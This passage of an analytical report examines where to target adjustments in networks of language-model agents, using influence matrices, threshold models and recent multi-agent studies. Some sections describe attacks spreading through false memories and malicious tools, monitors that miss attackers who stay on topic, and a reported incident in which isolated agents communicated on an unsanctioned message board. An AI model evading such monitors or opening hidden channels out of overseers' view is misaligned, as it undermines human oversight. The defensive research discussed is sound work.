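In the linear model, such a mistake can matter little. If β is 0.3 and an attack raises one worker's baseline for a harmful action by one unit, the total rises by 2.03 without any defence. Of that rise, 1.03 comes from the agents' responses to one another. Cutting the worker's outgoing link prevents all of this spread. Cutting the orchestrator's outgoing links leaves only the orchestrator's own response of 0.3, so an operator who cannot tell which worker is the source can still prevent most of the spread.

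This was a single question, though, and the agents in these tests could still reach a decision without the central agent because they all answered the same question and took a majority vote. In the briefing system, cutting off the orchestrator would stop the work, and it would not protect the staff if the orchestrator could still send out a briefing containing the false claim. The operator would do better to have the monitor correct or hold the orchestrator's messages and check the finished briefing too.

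Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, found that cutting off only the attackers also leaves agents they have already misled to keep spreading the error. They had attackers act in one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with the misled agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the first defence was 11 points higher for false memories and 30 points higher for malicious tools. A misled orchestrator would be especially harmful, since it writes to every worker.

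Zhou and colleagues' own method keeps the links between agents in place. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that looks safe, and has a language model correct the replies of misled agents. In random networks of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of attacks through false memories from 38.3% to 6.1%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 18.0%. Averaged over chains, trees and stars, the success rate of the same attack was about 8 percentage points lower with their method than with G-Safeguard. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with BlindGuard, and their method still needs labelled attacks for training.

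The correction step suits an orchestrator better than cutting its links does. Copying a safe agent is less suitable for the briefing system, because a copy of one worker would have the wrong part of the question, and several copies of the same agent would probably repeat its mistakes.

Both methods add little overhead. BlindGuard lengthened three rounds of discussion from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes, and Zhou and colleagues' method increased the models' input text by 7.2% and their output text by 9.3%. Without an attack, accuracy with BlindGuard stayed within two points of the unprotected system's. But cutting off a harmless agent does more damage when each agent has its own part of the task than when others are answering the same question.

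BlindGuard's errors also suggest that an orchestrator may be hard to monitor. Miao and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged harmless agents that set out their reasoning in an unusual way, and missed attackers who stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. An orchestrator writes queries and summaries while the workers write drafts, so a monitor that compares agents with each other may flag the orchestrator even when nothing is wrong. Comparing the orchestrator's messages with its earlier ones would probably work better.

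## When the network on paper is not the network in use

A ranking by column sums depends on the influence matrix, which can be wrong even after careful measurement. Agents may influence each other through undeclared links, or a declared link may carry no influence. Links may also change with the task or over time, and the adjustment itself may create new ones. In the solved star, an undeclared channel can triple the total without changing which agent ranks first, but declared links that carry no influence can reverse the ranking.

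### Links nobody declared

The workers in the briefing system have no channel between them, but they might save their notes in the same folder and read each other's. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI evaluation organisation METR, as summarised in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

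Suppose each worker checks more when the notes in the folder show that the others are checking a lot. The folder then adds twelve directed links between workers. If each has a weight of 0.5, half that of a declared link, the equations for the star with β at 0.3 become:

h = 1 + 1.2w

w = 1 + 0.3h + 0.45w

The new term is 0.3 × 0.5 for each of the three other workers. The solution is 9.21 for the orchestrator and 6.84 for each worker, so the total is 36.58 instead of 11.56.

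| Weight of the links between workers | Total checking | Gain from adjusting the orchestrator | Gain from adjusting a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the declared network) | 11.56 | 3.44 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 13.29 | 3.84 | 2.36 |
| 0.3 | 19.27 | 5.22 | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 36.58 | 9.21 | 6.84 |
| 0.6 | 68.60 | 16.60 | 13.00 |

At a weight of about 0.71 the stability condition fails, so the model gives no valid answer for a weight of 1.

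The orchestrator ranks first in every row because the matrix is symmetric, so the gains equal the actions, and 1 + 1.2w is larger than w whenever w is positive. But an operator who trusted the declared network would expect a unit adjustment to the orchestrator to add 34 claims, when it would add 92 at a weight of 0.5. The ratio of the orchestrator's gain to a worker's also falls from 1.69 to 1.35.

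The error is smaller if the agents respond to each other only a few times. After two rounds, the total is 12.9 with the folder, 40% more than the 9.2 without it. The threefold difference appears only if they keep responding until their checking settles.

A one-way link can affect the ranking more. Suppose only one worker writes notes and the other three read them. At a weight of 0.5, adjusting that worker adds 3.14, compared with 2.17 for each of the others and 3.89 for the orchestrator. The note-writer ranks above the orchestrator if the other workers respond more strongly to its notes than to the orchestrator.

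Ordinary logs may not reveal any of this. If the operator calculates the baselines from the logged actions and the declared links, each worker seems to have a baseline of 4.08. The model then matches the logs exactly but still underestimates the effect of an adjustment. Running a worker alone, without the folder, would show that its baseline is really 1.

An operator can also detect the folder with a probe that has one worker verify ten more claims while the orchestrator's messages stay fixed. In the declared network, the other three workers should not change. With the folder at a weight of 0.5, each verifies 1.5 more claims. With 32 runs with the probe, 32 without it, and the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the standard error for one worker is about one claim, so any single change could be due to chance. The three changes total 4.5 claims, with a standard error of about 1.7 if the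 workers vary independently, so the total is much stronger evidence.

An operator should therefore be careful about deleting every link that is not statistically significant. One of the twelve links on its own would raise the total by only 0.63, but all twelve together raise it by 25.

### Links that carry no influence

A declared link may have no effect because the message arrives too late or because the receiver has instructions to ignore that kind of message. For example, some workers might ignore the orchestrator's queries even though every worker still influences the orchestrator.

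| Workers that respond to the orchestrator | Gain from adjusting the orchestrator | Gain from adjusting a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

If no worker responds, the orchestrator is the worst agent to adjust, although it still has the most links in the diagram and the most messages in the logs. It also verifies the most claims, because the workers influence it. Probing the orchestrator would reveal the problem.

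A link that has no effect on checking may still matter for security. A worker that ignores queries about sources might follow a malicious instruction sent through the same channel, so the operator should exclude the link from this calculation but still monitor it.

### Links that change with the task or over time

An orchestrator may return many drafts on hard questions and hardly any on easy ones. Suppose β is 0.2 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, and the two types are equally common. A unit adjustment to the orchestrator adds 2.14 on easy questions and 7.22 on hard ones, or 4.68 on average. Using the average β of 0.3 would give 3.44 instead. The effect grows faster than β, so the operator should calculate the column sums for each type of question and then average them.

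Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If β is 0.1 on half the questions and −0.1 on the other half, its average is zero, and all five agents appear equally good to adjust, each with a gain of 1. Adjusting the orchestrator on the first half and a worker on the second gives an average gain of 1.20. This is possible with new instructions that apply only to certain questions, but not with retraining that changes an agent for all of them.

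Links also change when a supplier updates a model, when agents accumulate memories of earlier briefings, or when a new agent joins. Repeating every probe each month would cost too much for most operators. They can instead repeat only the probe of the agent they have chosen to adjust, since the decision depends most on that agent's influence.

### Links that form because of the adjustment

People sometimes form new connections in response to an intervention. *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (Kor, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from crime policy. Programmes in Boston and Chicago targeted particular gangs and their most central members. Violence sometimes fell for a while, but many offenders regrouped or moved to other illegal activities. During the "War on Drugs" in the United States, gangs recruited new members to replace those who were imprisoned.

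In the briefing system, a stricter orchestrator might lead workers to look for easier ways to get their drafts accepted. Suppose the operator raises the orchestrator's baseline from 1 to 2, which should raise the total from 11.56 to 15. The workers then start reading each other's notes and skip claims that a colleague seems to have covered. If these new links have a weight of −0.5, the total is 9.63, lower than before the adjustment.

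Even a weak tendency of this kind can cancel the benefit. The adjustment lowers the total if each worker verifies about 0.08 fewer claims for every claim that each colleague verifies. The adjustment can also fail without any new link, if the workers start to ignore an orchestrator that sends too many queries. If they responded half as strongly to its queries, the total would be 10.24.

Measurements made before the adjustment cannot detect these changes, because new links have not yet formed and existing ones have not yet weakened. The operator can include possible changes in the calculation, then probe the workers again after adjusting the orchestrator.

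### How far a small error can spread

A small mistake about a network can have a large effect when influences are strong. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each have their own idea of the game. Each player calculates the equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing, then plays its own part in that equilibrium. If the players' beliefs differ, their combined actions may not be an equilibrium of any of those games.

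The game-to-real gap is a player's actual cost minus the cost it predicted. In the linear-quadratic game, where cost is the negative of payoff, the main theorem gives an exact formula for the gap when players disagree about the baselines. With one action per player, it reduces to:

gapᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ βgᵢⱼ (the action i expected from j − the action j took)

When players' actions are complements, a player loses if the others do less than it expected. It loses more if it is very active itself or if its link to them is strong.

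Ferguson and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large however small the disagreement about baselines or links, even among networks that meet their stability condition. For a given network, they prove an upper bound on the gap that is proportional to 1/s², where s is the smallest singular value of I − βG. This factor is 6.25 for the declared star and about 55 when the shared folder is added at a weight of 0.5. The folder therefore makes the bound on other errors about nine times looser.

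Centrality is not a reliable guide to which errors matter most. In an example with ten players, player 4 overestimates one other player's baseline by 1. The gap for player 4 is 3.11 if the error is about player 5, the most central player, but 3.78 if it is about player 3, which is less central. The gap depends on how player 4 is connected to the player it misjudges and on the routes the two share.

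These results are about players' costs, not an operator's predictions, but the operator's own error follows a similar rule. If the operator overlooks a weak link from agent k to agent i, the error in the predicted total is approximately:

k's action × strength of the link × i's column sum

For one of the workers' hidden links, this is 2.03 × 0.15 × 2.03, or about 0.62, close to the exact 0.63. The operator should therefore look hardest for missing links from very active agents to agents with high column sums. The approximation fails when many links are missing at once, as in the folder example.

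### Choosing when the links are uncertain

An operator may prefer an agent with less influence if its influence is more certain. In *Robust Intervention in Networks*, Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025) consider a planner who knows the average and variance of each influence but not how errors in the estimates are related. The planner wants to keep outcomes close to a target and prepares for the most harmful relationship between the errors. In an example with two agents, the best plan moves resources away from the more influential agent once its influence becomes too uncertain.

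A simpler case shows why. Suppose the operator wants to raise total checking by a set amount, can adjust only one agent, and can make the adjustment as large as necessary. If adjusting the agent by one unit adds m on average, with a standard deviation of v, the smallest possible expected squared error is this fraction of the squared target:

v² / (m² + v²)

If the orchestrator's effect averages 3.44 with a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 25%. If a worker's effect averages 2.03 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the fraction is 13%, so the worker is the better choice despite its smaller average effect.

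This objective penalizes too much checking as heavily as too little. That makes sense if extra checking would delay the briefing past a deadline. An operator who wants as many verified claims as possible should still choose the agent with the larger average effect, unless they are especially concerned about a poor result.

The worst case in this model also weakens the argument for spreading a budget to reduce risk. Independent errors in different links partly cancel out, but Jeong and colleagues show that in the worst case the errors all push in the same direction. A missed shared folder is an error of this kind, because it changes all five agents' column sums at once.

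### Asking the agents about the network

A planner that doesn't know the network could ask each agent about its part of it. *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) describes a method for a planner who sets a price for each activity and offers every agent the same prices. The closest equivalent for an operator would be one instruction template for all agents, with a choice of how much to emphasise figures, quotations or sources.

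In each round, the planner picks an agent at random and follows two random chains of influence back from it, moving at each step from an agent to one that influences it. Long chains are rarer than short ones. The planner asks the agents along the way how many others influence them. It also asks the selected agent and the agents at the ends of the chains how the current prices fit their preferences, but doesn't ask for the full details of their technologies. It then changes the prices slightly and repeats the process. Each round gives a rough estimate that is correct on average.

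An agent might lie to move the prices in its favour. Zhang and colleagues' main defence is that the agent doesn't know which lie would help. Whether it gains by overstating or understating its preference depends on how much of its centrality comes from other agents. The planner adds to this uncertainty by sending several descriptions of the chains, only one of which is real. An agent that judges every lie by its worst possible outcome then does best by reporting almost truthfully. The proof covers agents that scale their whole report up or down, and a more optimistic agent may still lie.

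If reports are truthful, the expected squared error in the prices falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The number of rounds required depends on how much the agents differ in their preferences and network positions, not directly on the number of agents. In a simulation with 1,000 agents and very weak spillovers, the average error was 22% when agents could lie freely and 0.2% with well-designed decoys. With spillovers five times stronger, the error was 8.6% when agents could lie freely and 8.9% with the decoys. Every agent reported truthfully with the decoys, but stronger spillovers make the random chains noisier.

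This method fits the briefing system poorly. Zhang and colleagues identify the star as the worst case. Their conditions require β to be below 0.125 in a star with four workers, but the solved star has a β of 0.3. The operator also can't learn from shared prices which agent to adjust. The method gives most weight to the agents most influenced by others, because those agents benefit most when everyone does more.

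The incentive result also assumes that agents want to influence the prices and are cautious about uncertainty, which may not be true of language models. An operator who can probe its own agents gets better evidence from their behaviour than from their reports. Polling is more promising for a very large network whose agents have similar numbers of links, particularly if other organisations run many of the agents.

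### Changing the links as well as the agents

An operator who finds an undeclared channel can close it instead of adjusting the agents that use it. Suppose the action in the star is harmful and the workers encourage one another through the folder to take it, with a weight of 0.5. Lowering the orchestrator's baseline to zero reduces the total by 9.2. Closing the folder reduces it by 25, though it leaves the 11.56 that the declared network produces.

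Kor and colleagues study how a planner should divide one budget between baselines and links to maximise the sum of payoffs, with quadratic costs for both. When the original baselines are close to zero, the best change in a link is proportional to the product of the two agents' eigenvector centralities, as long as the link stays within its allowed range. If the agents' actions are complements, the planner strengthens every link, and strengthens links between central agents the most.

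For substitutes, some of these scores are negative, which divides the agents into two groups. The plan strengthens links between the groups and weakens links within them. In a four-agent example from an earlier version of the paper (Kor and Zhou, 2022), the link between agents 1 and 3, which are in different groups, rises from 0.7 to 0.96, while the link between agents 1 and 2, which are in the same group, falls from 0.6 to 0.49.

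Kor and Zhou find that a planner with a small budget should spend nearly all of it on baselines, while one with a large enough budget should also rebuild the network. If the agents' actions are complements, the rebuilt network should link every agent to every other at the maximum weight. If they are substitutes, it should have two groups of equal or nearly equal size, with every possible link between the groups and none within them.

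In the briefing system, applying the result for complements would mean opening channels between the workers, as the shared folder does. Kor and Zhou limit the weight of each link so that no network the planner can build violates the stability condition. With five agents and a β of 0.3, the limit is just under 0.83. A fully connected network at a weight of 0.8 would multiply every baseline by 25, and would be unstable if the true β were slightly higher than estimated. A linear model is not a good enough reason to build such a network, particularly since the same channels would also spread errors and harmful behaviour.

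### Comparing several plausible networks

The operator can list several plausible influence matrices instead of relying on one. Some can come from varying the measured links within their margins of error. Others should account for specific problems, such as a shared folder or workers who ignore queries, and for changes that the adjustment might cause. The next table shows six possibilities for the briefing system. For each, the operator can compare the best plan with one that adjusts all five agents equally.

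| Possible network | Gain from the orchestrator | Gain from a worker | Loss from equal adjustment, quadratic costs | Loss from equal adjustment, linear costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared star, β = 0.3 | 3.44 | 2.03 | 3% | 33% |
| Workers reinforce each other, weight 0.5 | 9.21 | 6.84 | 1% | 21% |
| Workers rely on each other's checks, weight −0.5 | 2.43 | 1.19 | 5% | 41% |
| Two workers ignore the orchestrator | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.4% | 15% |
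| All workers ignore the orchestrator | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Declared star, β = −0.1 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1% | 7% |

If every agent takes the same resources to adjust, the orchestrator ranks first in four of the six networks and is a reasonable choice. If adjusting the orchestrator takes 1.5 times the resources of adjusting a worker, it ranks first in only two, one of which is the declared star. No agent would then be a clear choice, and the operator should spread its effort evenly.

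If networks are counted this way, an operator could make the orchestrator win by listing ten versions of the declared star. To prevent this, the operator should weight each network by how likely it seems, and set the weights before calculating the rankings. The operator also shouldn't drop networks that fail the stability condition without saying so. These networks have the strongest influences, so dropping them would make the predicted effects look smaller and more certain than they are.

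Spreading effort evenly is a safe fallback when costs are quadratic, since it loses at most about 5% in any of the six networks. When costs are linear, it loses up to 41%, while putting the whole budget into the orchestrator loses at most 33%. An operator with linear costs and no clear favourite should choose the plan whose largest loss is smallest.

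## When agents do not respond in proportion

The rankings so far assume that effects add up and that doubling an adjustment doubles its effect. In the solved star, raising the orchestrator's baseline by ten claims adds 34 to the total, and raising one worker's by ten adds 20. Doing both should add about 55, and raising the orchestrator's by twenty should add 69. These two properties let an operator rank the agents once and use the ranking for any budget. They fail if an agent can check only a limited amount, or if it changes its behaviour only when enough others have changed theirs.

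### Using the slopes at the current state

The linear solution is still a fair approximation for small changes if the operator replaces βG with a matrix of slopes, J:

change in actions ≈ (I − J)⁻¹ × change in baselines

The entry Jᵢⱼ is the influence of agent j on agent i, measured with a small probe from the agents' current behavior. If the operator plans a large adjustment, the probe should be about as large, because the influence may change with the size of the adjustment.

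Suppose each worker's part of a briefing contains only 25 claims. In the solved star, each worker verifies about 20, so it can still verify more. Raising the orchestrator's baseline by ten claims brings every worker to 25 and adds 34 claims to the total, as the linear model predicts. The workers then have nothing left to verify, so raising the baseline by another ten adds only those ten. The doubled adjustment therefore adds 44 claims instead of the predicted 69. The slopes from the orchestrator to the workers have fallen from 0.3 to zero, which an operator would see by measuring them again.

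Near a tipping point, the approximation fails more seriously. Let p be the slope of a worker's response to the orchestrator, and q the slope of the orchestrator's response to each worker. All the column sums in the star contain the factor 1/(1 − 4pq), which grows without limit as 4pq approaches 1, just as the solved star's total does when β approaches 0.5. The formula still predicts a proportional change, but the real system may jump to a different state, and the slopes at the starting point don't show what that state would be.

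### A star with thresholds

Thresholds are easiest to see if each agent is either careful or careless. Suppose a worker is careful if the orchestrator is, and the orchestrator is careful if at least two workers are. All five agents start out careless, and adjusting an agent makes it careful whatever the others do.

| Agents the operator adjusts | Careful agents at the end |
|---|---|
| One worker | 1 |
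| Two workers | 5 |
| Three workers | 5 |
| The orchestrator | 5 |
| The orchestrator and one worker | 5 |

Adjusting one worker makes only that worker careful. Adjusting a second also makes the orchestrator careful, which then makes the other two workers careful. The second adjustment therefore adds four careful agents, while the first adds one and a third would add none. No single score for a worker can represent all three cases.

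Testing one agent at a time would mislead the operator here. Each worker seems to have no influence, because the orchestrator ignores a single careful worker. The orchestrator seems to be worth five workers, so a ranking by effect per unit of cost would choose it unless adjusting it cost more than five times as much as adjusting a worker. But adjusting two workers achieves the same result as adjusting the orchestrator, so it is the better choice whenever the orchestrator costs more than twice as much to adjust as one worker. The operator would have to test workers in pairs to find this out. Four workers form only six pairs, and one pair is enough if the workers are interchangeable.

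The threshold also makes a behavior harder to reverse than to start. If all five agents are careful and a faulty update makes two workers careless, the orchestrator still has two careful workers and the carelessness doesn't spread. If the update reaches a third worker, all five agents become careless. A fault in the orchestrator makes them all careless immediately. For the same reason, an operator would have to fix either the orchestrator or three workers, not just two, to stop a harmful action that all five agents have adopted.

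Once all five agents are careful, the operator could withdraw the adjustment and they would stay careful, since each now has reason to. This is true only if the agents can see what the others did last time. In a briefing system whose agents keep no memory and begin each briefing careless, the effect would end when the operator withdrew the adjustment.

An operator could also change the threshold. If new instructions made the orchestrator careful whenever at least one worker was, adjusting one worker would be enough to make all five agents careful, and a faulty update would have to reach all four workers before the orchestrator became careless.

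### Measuring how agents respond to their contacts

Language models don't usually have such sharp thresholds. Their answers vary, so the chance of a response rises over some range. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured such responses and tested whether those responses predict how a whole network behaves.

Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post, using three kinds of network and four posts. The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and were instructed to maximise engagement. Each was told how many of the accounts it followed had already shared the post, and an agent that declined was asked again only when more of those accounts had shared it. Baumann and Starnini also tested a single agent 200 times on each combination of contacts and sharers and recorded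 how often it agreed to share.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, an agent shared a post on the right to own a gun 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

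To predict a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini first worked out the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have. If f(m, k) is the chance that it agrees on one occasion, this is:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent agrees to share with probability 0.1 after seeing one other agent share, 0.2 after seeing a second and 0.5 after seeing a third. The chance that it has shared by then is 64%. Chances calculated this way are then used in an existing theory of how cascades spread through networks.

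The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The close match is not very surprising, because the agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two counts, so the measurement included everything they could respond to.

The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. In a network with a few hubs, the averaged response predicted that almost any initial group would set off a large cascade, but in the simulations it took about 6% to 15% of the agents to start one. In a sparse network, the averaged response instead failed to predict a cascade of the gun post that started from under 2% of the agents and reached about 73%. The direction of the error depends on the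 post, so no correction based on the network alone can fix it.

They also tested an approximation similar to the slope-based one. It treats the error in the cascade's size as proportional to the error in the response, with a factor that goes to infinity at the tipping point, much as 1/(1 − 4pq) does in the star. The approximation was mostly within 20% when the true and averaged responses led to similar cascades, but it failed when only one of the two responses tipped the network.

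The operator of the briefing system therefore cannot measure how a worker responds to one orchestrator and assume that the orchestrator responds to four workers in the same way. A measurement with four workers also might not hold after the company added four more. Measuring the responses is manageable in a small system. If the workers are interchangeable, the orchestrator has five cases (zero to four careful workers) and a worker has two, so 200 trials of each case would take 1,400 trials. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post in the network with hubs, where one agent had 155 contacts.

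They conclude that an audit or a change of instructions should begin with the hubs, because errors in the hubs' responses change the predicted outcome most. They didn't test such an intervention, and their evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Real agents would also see what their contacts wrote, not just how many had shared.

### States that outlast their cause

A temporary adjustment may have a lasting effect if it tips the system. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, they told one randomly chosen agent which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

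Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the responses fitted one S-shaped curve:

chance of choosing A = ½ {1 + tanh[c(m + d)]}

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The conformity strength c (β in the paper) measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and the bias d (h in the paper) is its own leaning towards A. If c is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, the group has two stable states, one where most agents support A and one where most support B.

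Suppose A means opening every source, c is 2, and most agents in a large group start out careless. The operator raises the bias towards A and later lowers it.

| Bias towards careful work (d) | Share of careful agents | Share predicted from the slope at d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | – |
| 0.25 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.30 | 99% | 11% |
| Back to 0.20 | 99% | 6% |

The first increase of 0.05 has nearly the effect the linear model predicts. The second increase of the same size moves almost every agent out of the careless state, because that state disappears once the bias passes about 0.27. Lowering the bias to 0.20 again doesn't return the agents to it; the operator would have to lower the bias below −0.27. An operator who tried the smaller adjustment and saw little change might abandon the plan just before it would have worked.

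De Marzo and colleagues also found this dependence on history in simulations where they added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. With one model and one pair of opinions, the group switched to the other opinion and kept it after the added agents were gone. With the same model and a different pair, renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group returned to its first opinion even after the added agents had outnumbered it by more than four to one. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not show a lasting switch on the first pair.

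Tipping is common but not universal. According to the fitted curves, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side it would not have chosen from an even start for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. The curves also predicted well which groups stayed on that side when the researchers started them there. The paper calls these groups misaligned because they hold an opinion that goes against their own leaning, whether or not that opinion is harmful. In the star, workers see only the orchestrator, so the operator would have to adapt this formula before using it.

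A threshold in the number of adjusted agents is harder to establish. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online discussion among 200 agents with profiles based on Reddit users, and added agents that always argued against the majority. Adding 5 or 20 of these agents had no detectable effect. Adding 40 did, and the effect was larger with 80 and 160. The researchers interpret this as a critical mass.

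A proportional response could produce much the same result. In their main experiment on the same topic, 80 added agents raised the minority view by 12.5 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, 20 would raise it by about 3 points (six agents out of 200) and 5 by less than 1 point (about two agents). Changes that small are easy to miss among agents whose answers vary anyway. In another of their experiments, a single added agent in a group of 50 raised the minority view from 10.4% to 42.9% when every member saw its posts, so the effect must depend on more than the number of added agents.

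The same study has some evidence that the effect can last. When He and colleagues removed the 80 added agents after 10 rounds, opinion returned almost to where it would have been without them, but a rise of 5.5 points remained when they removed the agents after 30 rounds. They describe that rise as equivalent to the effect of leaving the agents in for all 50 rounds, though it is less than half the rise in the main experiment. A trial of a few briefings may therefore be too short to show an operator whether an effect will last.

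### The evidence for weighted averages

Some groups of language models behave in a nearly linear way. In one test in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, agents started with separate noisy estimates of a number and then discussed them. The linear theory predicts that the group's final estimate will be a weighted average of the initial ones, with weights calculated from who listens to whom. When the predicted estimate was higher by 1, the actual one was higher by 0.88 on average, and the prediction accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74). An unweighted average of the initial estimates accounted for only 28%.

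This supports the linear model, but in conditions that favour it. Averaging is a natural way to combine estimates of a number. In some runs, the prompt also told agents to keep some weight on their own first estimate, and the theory guarantees a close match only when they do.

The same paper reports a sharp change on a different task, a game where agents had to combine clues to identify a culprit. The researchers varied how widely each agent spread its attention over the others. In groups of six, accuracy was 0% at the three narrowest settings and 88% at the next one. This was partly because the software hid the messages of any agent whose weight was too low, so the clues became visible all at once. Many real systems also cut off what an agent can read, and they may have similar jumps.

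Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested averaging more directly. Eight models with up to 9 billion parameters gave the probability that a claim was true, saw another agent's probability, and gave a new one. Over 73,080 exchanges, the weight on the other agent's opinion was:

weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (other agent's opinion − old opinion)

Averaging requires a weight between 0 and 1. Some weights were negative, meaning the agent moved away from the other's opinion, and some new opinions were more extreme than both the agent's previous opinion and the other's. The weights also depended on the wording of the message.

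The linear model used for targeting allows negative influences, but the dependence on wording is a problem for it. An adjustment that changes how the orchestrator phrases its queries would also change the links the operator has measured.

The title's claim that the network does not matter goes too far. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents and found that a measure of how well connected the network is explained almost none of the difference in their final opinions. But in the classical theory, that measure predicts how fast a group agrees, not what it agrees on. Dhayalkar also didn't compare adjustments to different agents, so the test offers little help in choosing which ones to adjust. Another result is more worrying for an operator. Populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims, whatever the network, because each exchange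 pushed opinions slightly in the same direction. If every agent on a model drifts this way, the operator may need to change the model instead of choosing among its agents.

A nonlinear model can still be simple enough to use. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a model from the physics of magnets to groups of AI agents. In this model, each agent tends to reduce its disagreement with those around it. The fitted model predicted how groups would answer questions that were not used to fit it, and it also worked on new kinds of network. On questions with a right answer, agents that currently had that answer influenced others more than agents that did not. A fixed influence matrix would not capture this, because an agent's influence changes with what it believes.

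### Placing adjustments when agents have thresholds

Well-connected agents are usually the best ones to adjust first in threshold models, as in the linear model for complements. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to pick the same word from two options. The agents followed response rules that earlier research had extracted from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of calling a model during the simulation.

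After the whole population had settled on one word, the researchers fixed some agents on the other word and looked for the smallest share of fixed agents that would convert everyone in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median share was 3% when the fixed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were random, and 35% when they were the least connected. The order was the same in every condition they tested. The result is relevant to operators who want to establish a better convention or to know which agents an attacker would choose.

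The advantage of hubs seems to come almost entirely from their number of links. The best-connected 3% of agents have about 18% of all link ends, a random 16% have 16%, and the least-connected 35% have about 17%, so in all three cases it took about a sixth of the links to tip the population. This makes sense if each meeting begins with a randomly chosen link, as it did in the paper's main simulations, because an agent then meets others in proportion to its links. An operator who pays the same amount for every agent should choose hubs, but might gain little from doing so if the cost grows with an agent's traffic, as it does for a monitor that reads every message.

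Most of these populations were also easier to tip than groups in which everyone meets everyone. An operator who tests agents in such a group could therefore overestimate how resistant they will be in a network.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* reports the test that comes closest to replacing an agent. Each agent in a network had to choose a different colour from its neighbours. The researchers gave two positions to a stronger model and the rest to a weaker one. Putting the stronger agents in the best-connected positions instead of the least-connected ones avoided 1.5 conflicts in networks of 8 agents and 10.6 in networks of 50.

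The gain depended on the network having real hubs. In small-world networks, where agents have similar numbers of links, hub placement was better by 2.2 conflicts with 16 agents but worse by 2.9 with 32. The researchers call this reversal suggestive because they did not keep the results of the separate runs and could not check whether it was due to chance. On a coding benchmark where each agent had its own milestones, hub placement was better in one replication and worse by about the same amount in another. If agents' work hardly depends on one another's, there is little reason to expect position to matter.

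When the operator cannot adjust a hub, it must choose whether to concentrate its adjustments in one group or spread them across several. Suppose the company runs two separate teams like the threshold star, and a supplier controls both orchestrators. The operator can adjust only the workers, and it may not know whether an orchestrator needs two or three careful workers before it becomes careful.

| Workers adjusted in each team | Careful agents if an orchestrator needs two | Careful agents if it needs three |
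|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 | 6 |

If the threshold is known to be two, an operator who can afford two workers should put both in one team, because one in each team would influence nobody. With four workers, the best plan is two in each team, since a third worker in a team that has already tipped adds nothing. Under the linear model, all plans with the same number of workers are equally good when costs are linear, and spreading workers evenly is better when costs are quadratic.

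If the threshold is equally likely to be two or three workers per team, the operator should sometimes put three in one team. With three workers to adjust, putting all of them in one team guarantees five careful agents, while splitting them two and one gives 4.5 on average. With four, putting two in each team gives 7 on average but only 4 if the threshold is three. Putting three in one team and one in the other gives 6 either way, which a cautious operator might prefer.

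Simulations of people and firms support both halves of this advice. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) models firms that adopt a technology when enough of their more successful neighbours have. Starting with hubs, or with firms that connect different parts of the network, was far more effective than starting at random or in one cluster. But when a firm needed at least two successful adopters before it would follow, the technology spread only if the initial group was large enough and clustered.

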